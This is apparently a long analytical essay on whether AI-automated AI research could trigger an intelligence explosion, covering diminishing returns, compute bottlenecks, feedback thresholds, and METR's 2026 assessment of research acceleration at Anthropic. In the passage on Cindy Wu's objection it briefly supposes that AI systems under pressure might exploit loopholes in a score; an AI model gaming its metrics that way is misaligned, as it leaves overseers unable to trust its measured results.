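The semiconductor industry had to recruit more people to keep improving chips, but the number of AI researchers might grow as chips improve. Each doubling in semiconductors took 14% more research effort than the last. If each doubling of capacity also doubled the number of researchers, and twice as many researchers did twice as much, the next doubling would take only 57% as long as the one before (1.14 divided by 2). If researchers duplicated some of each other's work, so that doubling the staff raised output by only 41%, the 14% of extra effort would have raised output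 by only 7%, and each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before (1.07 divided by 1.41). Diminishing returns as steep as those in semiconductors would therefore slow an explosion but not prevent it.

Thorstad replies that fishing-out comes from the problems themselves, so replacing the researchers cannot remove it, and that even a mild decline in output per researcher becomes very large over many rounds. Both points are correct, but the number of researchers also compounds, and in this example it grows faster than the difficulty of the problems. A fall in output per researcher therefore can't show whether acceleration will fade unless we also know how many more researchers each improvement provides.

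The semiconductor figures don't settle whether acceleration would fade in AI either. A better chip design can't add AI researchers until factories have made the chips, and AI software may run out of easy improvements sooner than chips did.

### The part that won't speed up

Thorstad takes his example of a bottleneck from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the remaining tenth cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. For example, a 100-day research project might consist of 90 days of thinking, coding and analysis, which AI can speed up, and a 10-day physical test, which it can't. The project would still take at least 10 days.

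| Speed-up of the first 90 days | Time for the whole project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 55 days | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 19 days | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 days | 9.2 times |
| Unlimited | 10 days | 10 times |

Most of the benefit comes early. Going from ten times to a hundred times faster on the automated part less than doubles the overall speed, and any further speedup of that part adds less than a tenth.

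Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion, but his example shows only a limit on its pace. At that limit, researchers would still get through ten years of work in one. AI could also raise the limit by taking over part of the slow step. Cutting the unavoidable ten days to one would raise it from ten times to a hundred. His conclusion therefore holds only if some share of the work can't be automated or redesigned for as long as the explosion would otherwise last.

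### Can researchers replace experiments?

In AI research, the most likely bottleneck is computing power, or compute, for experiments. A team that is short of compute can adapt somewhat by thinking harder about which experiments to run, trying ideas on small models first, or stopping unpromising runs early. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Labour can largely stand in for compute if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1 the two are complements, and a shortage of either limits what the other can achieve.

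The next table shows why this matters so much. Compute stays fixed while AI multiplies the amount of research labour, and the figures show how much total research effort rises. (The two inputs start with equal weight.)

| | 10 times the labour | 100 times | A million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| σ = 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| σ = 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 |

With σ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers achieve no more than twice as much. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out how σ affects the conditions for an explosion driven by software alone, with the stock of chips fixed. When σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, which is that λ must exceed β so that extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. When σ is exactly 1, the condition is harder to meet because only labour's share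 of λ counts. When σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

To estimate σ, they collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The laboratories responded by using so much more compute that its share of their spending rose, as happens when one input can replace another. This version of the model gives σ = 2.58, a value at which an explosion looks possible.

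The second version counts near-frontier experiments, which are test runs on the scale of the largest current models. As those models grew, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. In this version, the laboratories' rising spending on compute suggests that they cannot do without it. The estimate drops to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest possible true value. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

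Neither estimate is reliable. The laboratories don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of the amount used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. If the first estimate described research correctly, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result, but doing so changed it completely.

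The study still helps locate the disagreement, which is about whether small experiments reveal how large models will behave. If they do, researchers can replace much of the compute; otherwise, the need for compute grows with the models. Learning from experiments a thousandth of the size makes research more productive, but it does not alter the condition for an explosion as long as that factor stays fixed. That could change if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small experiments.

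Similar reasoning applies to the whole economy. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes what Jones and Tonetti call "endogenous dampening": as AI workers become abundant, each additional one adds less, because output depends increasingly on the tasks that only people can do. The article's baseline leaves this effect out by setting σ at 1, but the article argues that automating the remaining tasks fast enough can offset it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about bottlenecks in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Sceptics doubt the assumptions such models make about how quickly the hard tasks will be automated.

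### Waiting for the next model

The time needed to train each new model might also hold back an explosion. If every generation needs a three-month training run, even brilliant AI researchers can produce only four generations a year.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) treat the time needed to train new models as one of the two main obstacles to a software-driven explosion, alongside the fixed supply of compute. They respond that better algorithms have historically made training more efficient, so laboratories could use some of the improvement to shorten their runs. Suppose the first run takes four months and each generation makes training four times as efficient. The laboratory could use a factor of two to halve the length of the next run, and the other factor of two to train a better model. The runs would then take four months, two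 months, one month, and so on, adding up to less than eight months however many there are.

This is a good answer to the claim that training time must stay constant, but a laboratory that shortens its runs gives up some of the improvement it could have had in each model. The research also has to produce a fourfold gain each time, in an interval that keeps halving. Ord showed that a vertical asymptote requires the generation time to approach zero rapidly, so there is none if runs eventually reach a minimum length.

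Eth and Davidson make the same reply about experiments, since better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. The reply works if laboratories can keep learning from experiments of today's size. Whitfill and Wu's second model gives a reason for doubt. In that model, an efficiency gain improves the frontier model and the experiments in equal proportion, so the laboratory can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

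### Naam's case and Patel's replies

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, has made the fullest recent case that the feedback loop is too weak. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) expects AI to progress extremely fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he tentatively estimates from the data that the feedback would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

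The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved in the opposite direction during 2026. He had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects it by 2030. Eleven days later, he answered objections from readers of that essay in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), and several of his answers also bear on Naam's points.

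Naam argues that AI is less useful for real research than benchmarks suggest, since OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding scores implied. A reader who uses AI at work put a similar objection to Patel. Patel largely agreed, saying that current systems are worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot edit his videos. His argument depends on AI being good at one occupation, AI research, whose results then improve AI at everything else. He expects this to produce as much progress in one year as there was in the about six years from GPT-3 to GPT-6. That sixfold speed-up is below the tenfold limit in the bottleneck example, so Patel could be right even if a tenth of research never gets faster.

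Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. At that rate, ten times as many tokens would yield roughly 25% more experiments. Patel's essay cites the rapid rise in OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents as evidence that AI is already speeding up progress. Usage among the heaviest tenth of users rose from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 in one summer. But usage is an input to research, and Naam's comparison shows that output can grow much more slowly. The number of experiments is also an imperfect measure of progress, because AI might help researchers choose better ones, and a shortage of compute could limit the number however capable the AI was.

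Naam also argues that progress keeps getting harder. He points to Anthropic's report that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace, which would leave little to accelerate it. Patel's comparison with mathematics suggests, though, that many easy discoveries may remain. He cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier because the main ideas were already available. AI has been especially good at this kind of discovery in mathematics, where it connects results from distant fields and persists long after a person would have given up.

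The comparison between mathematics and AI research is weakest on checking results. Checking a formal proof takes little compute, while testing a new training method may require a large, slow experiment. AI's success in mathematics shows that it can find ideas quickly, but not whether limited compute would hold back AI research.

Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that AI can only improve a score that somebody has defined, and that defining scores which can't be gamed is most of the work. Patel replied that AI research already has good ones, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Improvements found with a narrow measure also tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, and it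 also works for images. A measure can therefore be useful without covering everything people care about, though AI systems under pressure to raise a score might still exploit its loopholes.

Wu had also asked where the data would come from. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data accounted for more progress than better designs did in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The data improved mainly because machine-learning researchers got better at filtering text and generating it artificially. Patel infers that automated researchers could do this work without experts from other fields, which partly answers Tadepalli's objection that they would need data only other fields can supply. But the study covers pre-training, and later stages may depend more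 on tasks that experts design.

In September Naam saw no sign that progress was accelerating, but in November METR found an acceleration at Anthropic and attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) adds in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that METR relied on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Still, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

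This is compatible with Naam's main conclusion, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress when a company first uses AI heavily. Smith also summarises an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. Like the semiconductor figures, that result leaves both possibilities open, because the acceleration would end only if the resources required grew faster than research effort.

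In his second essay, Naam considers the millions of AI researchers that are supposed to drive an explosion. He takes experiments with parallel agents to suggest that adding agents solves many problems faster but does little to make harder problems solvable, and that the benefit may eventually stop growing. In Jones's research equation, this amounts to a low λ. If λ were 0.5, a billion agents would achieve as much as about 32,000 agents whose work never overlapped. If λ were 0.1, the equivalent would be about eight agents.

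This may be Naam's most damaging argument, because Chan and colleagues rely on huge numbers of copies to overcome diminishing returns. But he acknowledges that there have been few experiments and that agents may get better at dividing up their work.

### What each objection would rule out

These objections are often grouped together as scepticism about an intelligence explosion, but they have very different consequences.

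| Objection | Ruled out, if it is correct | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Each improvement supplies less research than the next one needs | Self-sustaining acceleration | A growth spurt, or fast and steady progress |
| Researchers can't replace compute | An explosion in software alone | An explosion once AI also speeds up the making of chips |
| A fixed tenth of research can't go faster | An asymptote, and any pace above ten times the old one | Ten years of progress in one |
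| Training has a minimum length | An asymptote | Exponential growth with very short doublings |
| Some tasks take longer to automate | An explosion before those tasks are automated | An explosion afterwards |
| Improvements come from many places | One project racing far ahead of the world | Explosive growth of the whole economy |

Only the first of these implies that there will be no explosion of any kind, and its defenders put it cautiously. Thorstad says the evidence for sustained acceleration is inadequate, but he does not say such growth is impossible. Naam's estimate is for the loop as it stands today, and he says the estimate should change as the data change.

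Several well-known arguments are only against a vertical asymptote, although readers often take them to show more. A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, rules out infinite growth rates and then says that exponential growth need not feel like an explosion, since a savings account paying 1% a year also grows exponentially. That is true of slow exponential growth, but doubling every month would feel like an explosion.

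*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that every feedback loop eventually meets a limiting factor. One of its examples is an invasive species, which spreads rapidly until it has covered all the available territory. But by then it has already harmed the native species. To show that acceleration would fade before it became an explosion, the argument also has to show that the limit is close.

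The objection from compute is the hardest to classify. Whitfill and Wu hold the supply of chips fixed because they ask what could happen soon after AI automates research. If AI and robots later expand that supply, the shortage only delays an explosion until the factories are built. The delay could be long. According to the article in World Commerce Review, an economy whose feedback is only just strong enough for explosive growth may take many decades to reach it.

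## How strong the feedback from AI to AI research is

How strongly better AI speeds up AI research determines whether each improvement supplies enough research for the next. In 2026 economists worked out how strong that feedback would have to be, and evaluators from METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to find out its actual strength.

### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues trace every path by which a 1% improvement in AI algorithms affects how fast algorithms improve. Their baseline model has two paths. In the first, the direct path, existing algorithms make the next ones easier or harder to find, even if AI does none of the research. In the second, which they call the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements faster.

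The total is the sum of the products of the elasticities along each path. Acceleration can sustain itself only if this total exceeds 1. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Weaker feedback | Stronger feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of 1% better algorithms on the pace of improvement | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Effect of 1% better algorithms on capability | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Effect of 1% more capability on the pace of improvement | 0.5% | 1% |
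| Core loop | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Total | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |
| Eleventh doubling, if the first takes a year | 4 years | 3 months |

The two cases look similar at first. The second doubling takes nearly fourteen months with the weaker feedback and ten and a half with the stronger.

This total is the exponent r in the power-law equation, and it can change over time. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. The total might be above 1 while AI was making the first process more efficient, then fall below 1 once the second used most of the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues think growth spurts of this kind are likely, because AI will probably be much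 better at some parts of model training than at others.

### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors whose product must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, the number of times algorithms double in efficiency for each doubling of research effort (λ/β in Jones's research equation). The second is how much research effort rises with capability, and the third is how much capability rises with better algorithms.

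One analysis puts the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency has grown about as fast as the inputs to research. By one estimate, algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, meaning that a given level of capability needs a third of the computing power it needed a year earlier. Research staff and the stock of chips have also each roughly tripled every year.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, as doubling training compute typically has. Tripling efficiency would therefore add about seven points.

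Tripling algorithmic efficiency has taken three times as much research effort. The seven points gained from one tripling must therefore roughly triple research effort themselves for the loop to produce the next tripling. The threshold is about 15% more effort per point.

The actual figure appears to be lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the system card for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, while an average of 15% would require a more than ninefold gain.

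Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. On these figures, it would need to strengthen by a factor of less than two, whereas Naam estimated a factor of five to ten.

### How firm the two figures are

The threshold is very sensitive to the growth rates used to calculate it. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold or even tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. Research inputs may be growing faster too, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. The table repeats the calculation with both efficiency estimates and with a hypothetical ninefold growth in research inputs.

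| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold if research inputs triple | Threshold if they grow ninefold |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% | 31% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | 27% |
| 10-fold | 7% | 15% |

With tenfold algorithmic progress and tripling inputs, the threshold drops below 9% and the conclusion reverses.

The estimate of 4.5 points per doubling is also uncertain. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms had improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, so some improvements may help only when compute also grows. Better algorithms would then add less capability on their own. If a doubling in efficiency added three points, the threshold would be 23%.

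The 9% is based on a fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the claim to mean that AI is as valuable as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster, and finds that very unlikely. Staff surveys are weak evidence in any case. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse response options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

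Even an accurate survey would overstate the feedback, because staff labour is only part of research effort. If labour and computing power count equally, making labour four times as productive only doubles research effort, an increase of 4.4% per point.

But an average over 16 points doesn't show whether the gain per point rose steeply. If the first eight points had added 2% each, the last eight must have added 17% each to reach a fourfold gain, and the loop would already have crossed the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is strengthening, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a test of research decisions at Anthropic, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models.

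### When AI does all the research

This calibration describes a loop in which people still do much of the work. Eth and Davidson asked in 2025 what would happen once AI did all the software research. Progress would then accelerate if the return to research were above 1, as in the model built on Jones's equation. They judged from past software progress that the returns could be high enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

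If research inputs triple each year, the figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected imply a return of 1 if algorithmic efficiency also triples, 1.1 if it grows 3.5-fold and 2.1 if it grows tenfold. Their central value is 1, the threshold for accelerating growth. At that value, fully automated research would keep software improving exponentially with no new staff or chips, and a slightly higher return would make the growth rate rise. Much of the apparent disagreement with Eth and Davidson therefore comes from how much of the research AI is doing.

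AI progress can also feed back into AI research through routes other than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models a network in which advances in one field make research in other fields more productive and higher output funds more research. Such a network can accelerate even if no field in it could do so alone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feedback within software has a strength of 0.8 and the feedback within chip design has a strength of 0.5. Suppose also that 1% better chips speed up software research by 0.6%, and 1% better software speeds up chip research by 0.3%. If software becomes 2% better and chips 1% better, the pace of software research rises by 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2%, and the pace of chip research by 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.1%. In both fields, the percentage increase in pace is 1.1 times the percentage improvement in the technology,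 so they accelerate together. This 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the network, and the condition for acceleration is that it exceeds 1.

Several assumptions drive their six-year singularity, which follows full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere:

- AI does the whole of software research, which no company has yet reported.
- The simulation's starting point is recent trends in AI progress, so the returns behind those trends have to persist through a much longer climb.
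- Gains spread from software to the rest of the economy, and the extra output pays for more research and equipment.
- Where some tasks still need people, AI takes them over fast enough to prevent a bottleneck.

The 5% matters because it opens the links between fields. There is little direct evidence of how strong those links are. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. They also note that opponents of data centres blocked at least 20 American projects in the first quarter of 2026. The links are easier to see inside AI companies. Their revenue has typically tripled each year and can buy more chips, although most still rely on investors to fund their research.

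### Anthropic's reports about its own research

Anthropic has published more than its rivals about how much AI helps it build AI. *When AI builds itself* reports that each Anthropic engineer was merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as engineers did before coding agents. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

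Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined what eight times as much code means for research. If the code is as good and concise as before, every standard economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

Tom's Hardware reports two more of the company's figures. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, each new model has to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. That gain is remarkable, but AI has its greatest advantage on this kind of work, where a computer can time the code within minutes.

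In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It had become less confident in this judgement because new models scored too close to the maximum on its most concrete tests for the tests to measure further gains. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of Anthropic's document gave a central estimate of just under two, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

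Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR was not paid, but Anthropic gave it free AI usage,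 which it used mostly to analyse the data. The team did not try the unreleased models and, according to Brinsa, did not ask to.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published part of the evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

| Basis | Pace relative to the earlier period |
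|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |

The interval in the first row is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa says it covers only the error in each model's score, and leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and the assumed difficulty of the benchmark tasks. METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

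Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the later acceleration look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, in which case comparing it with them understates its progress.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models also raises the estimate, from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR dated these internal models from the day most employees could use them. Including them makes it much harder to believe that Anthropic took one large step with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace, which someone could still argue from the public models alone.

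If AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, as METR guessed, it accounts for a rise from 1 to about 1.7. METR thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Outsiders cannot check the attribution because Anthropic redacted intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers accelerate. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

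*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's discussion thread from 2024, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Nobody attributed this to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement therefore doubled once, and Anthropic's might have doubled later simply because its large-scale reasoning training came later.

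This explanation fits the public scores and METR's view that other factors contributed at first. It does not fit METR's judgement that AI was driving most of the acceleration by October 2026, but the reasons for that judgement are redacted. Until more of the evidence is public, it seems reasonable to believe that Anthropic has sped up substantially, and to be less sure how much of the speed-up comes from feedback.

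### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubled progress implies a much larger effect on researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

The first step separates software from hardware. AI capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency, and training compute did not start growing faster, so software must account for the whole acceleration. To double the overall rate of progress, software must improve three times as fast as before if it used to supply half of the progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to supply two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

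Finding better software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, so if only labour increases, it must rise by the square of the desired speed-up. A two- to threefold speed-up in software would therefore require roughly four to nine times the labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. After several months, researchers need still more help to keep up the higher pace, and Cotra guesses that the labour speed-up is now around tenfold, as if every researcher lived through ten working days for each day outside. That is worth far more than ten times as many researchers. In informal polls, Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold on average. Brinsa reports that they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

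If capability keeps rising, researchers should get faster still, and the gains could compound. Cotra says that simply extrapolating this process implies superintelligence within a year.

A simplified calculation shows how a single doubling can lead to such a date. If one unit is the progress Anthropic used to make in a year, the past year brought two. Suppose the pace doubles after every two units. The next two units would take six months, the two after that three months, then six weeks, and so on. All these periods together would never exceed a year.

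The tenfold estimate depends heavily on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI has raised the overall pace only 1.3 times, and software used to supply half of the progress, software would now be improving 1.6 times as fast as before. The labour speed-up would then be about 2.6 times, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. The match with the staff polls is also weaker support than it looks, because people who use AI all day may misjudge how much it helps them.

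### Why a doubled pace leaves the question open

A one-time gain in research effort from AI can also double the pace of progress. Suppose research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, so the return to research is 1, and λ and β are both 0.6. A new AI tool then immediately triples research effort but gets no better afterwards. Algorithms start improving 1.9 times as fast as before. As the easy ideas run out, the pace falls to 1.3 times the old one after a year and 1.15 times after two.

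Anthropic's progress does not seem to have faded like this. That is evidence of feedback, since it suggests that AI's contribution has kept growing. But Anthropic also hired people and bought chips throughout the period, and growth in those inputs may have sustained a pace that feedback alone could not have.

Cotra's compounding rule is also only one of several that fit a single doubling. In the simplified calculation, the pace doubled after every two units of progress. If each doubling of the pace instead required twice as much progress as the last, the next four units would take a year, the following eight would take another year, and the pace would double every year without ever becoming infinite. If the pace stayed where it is, each year would bring two units. All three rules give the same result for the year METR measured.

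Cotra's tenfold estimate is compatible with feedback below Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. If labour counts for half of research effort, a tenfold rise in what researchers can do increases total effort about 3.2-fold. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, that is about 7.5% per point, half of what the central calibration requires. Anthropic's newest internal models probably score higher than Opus 4.8, which would lower the average further, but the most recent points may have added much more than the average.

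Davidson similarly divides the loop into three stages. In the first, more capable AI supplies more research labour, and Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than it seemed before METR's report. In the second, extra labour increases total research effort. Because Anthropic sped up without faster growth in compute, the doubling is evidence against some economists' view that a shortage of computing power would cancel almost any gain from labour. It does not rule out a shortage that takes effect a little later. In the third, research effort improves capability, and here the evidence has only slightly raised Davidson's estimate of how strong the feedback is.

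Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. That matters especially for the second stage, though Anthropic redacted the details. Even if AI takes over the research completely without setting off lasting acceleration, Davidson expects progress two or three times as fast as before, which he thinks is already more than people could handle.

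### Measurements that would decide it

The most useful measurement would be how much each new model adds to research effort, because it can be compared directly with the 15% threshold. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7. A company could randomly assign the newer model to some of its research teams and the older one to the rest, then compare how much each group achieves. Repeating the trial for every release would also show whether the effect is growing.

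Trials like this are hard to run outside AI companies. In early 2025, METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer when they used AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. METR (2026) thought AI had probably begun to speed developers up, but could say little about how much, because lower pay had changed who took part and the time spent on each task was hard to measure when developers ran several agents at once. An AI company could avoid the recruitment problem by assigning tools to its own staff, though it would still have to measure research progress as well as hours.

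Estimating the threshold also requires better data. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers. No public figures exist for spending on running AI researchers. A company could test whether labour can replace computing power by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

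*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. A saturated test understates what the newest models can do, so progress could appear to level off while it was still speeding up.

Good enough data could distinguish the two views. If several successive generations of models each added more research effort than the threshold requires, and progress kept speeding up after subtracting the effect of extra staff and chips, the feedback would be sustaining itself, at least for the time being. If the gain per point stayed below the threshold, or fell as the easy tasks ran out, progress would speed up only while companies could keep adding people and chips faster than before.

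## Whether acceleration can produce a sudden jump

When the pace of progress doubles, the capability curve becomes steeper but stays continuous. A jump, by contrast, puts capability far above its own trend. AI progress could therefore accelerate throughout a takeoff without ever jumping.

### Why a smooth curve contains no jump

Even the steepest curve in the opening table, which meets the blow-up condition and goes to infinity in year 10, passes through every level in order.

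An observer who assumes the wrong trend or looks too rarely can still see a jump on this curve. Suppose a forecaster records the first doubling, from 10 to 20 in five years, assumes exponential growth, and doesn't look again until the index reaches 160. At that rate the three further doublings would have taken 15 years, but they took less than four and a half, so the forecaster reports a jump of more than ten years even though the curve is smooth. This mistake is easy to make about AI because the public sees a new model every few months and has to guess how AI progressed in between.

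A sudden jump requires something besides acceleration to turn gradual change into abrupt change. It could be a threshold in the tasks, a quirk in how progress is measured, an unused resource, or a company's decision to release a model it had kept private.

### Tasks that need every step to work

Many tasks succeed only if every step does. A proof fails if one line is false, and one wrong command on a server can destroy a day's work. If an AI gets each of 100 steps right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing the task is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. The table shows how quickly this chance rises as the AI becomes more reliable.

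| Reliability per step | 10-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An AI that halved its error rate every six months would take about 20 months to go from 90% to 99% accuracy on each step. After the first six months, it would still fail the 100-step task more than 99% of the time. Fourteen months later, it would succeed more than a third of the time. Anyone who measured only whether it completed the task would see little progress for months and then an apparent breakthrough, even though the error rate had fallen steadily.

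The rows show why a whole field can still advance evenly. Short tasks cross the threshold early and long ones late, so if useful tasks come in all lengths, the total amount of work AI can do rises fairly steadily. The total can jump only if many valuable tasks share a threshold.

AI research might speed up suddenly when it no longer needs people. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI does all but one day's work a thousand times as fast. The project then takes 1.1 days. If AI takes over the last day's work too, it takes 0.1 days, so automating the final 1% makes research eleven times faster. But the effect depends on how much AI has already sped up the other 99 days' work. If AI did that work only ten times as fast as people, automating the last day would increase the pace by just 9%. Waiting for experiments and training runs would probably keep AI research closer to this second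 case. Even if research did become eleven times faster, capability would start rising much more steeply rather than jump instantly to a higher level.

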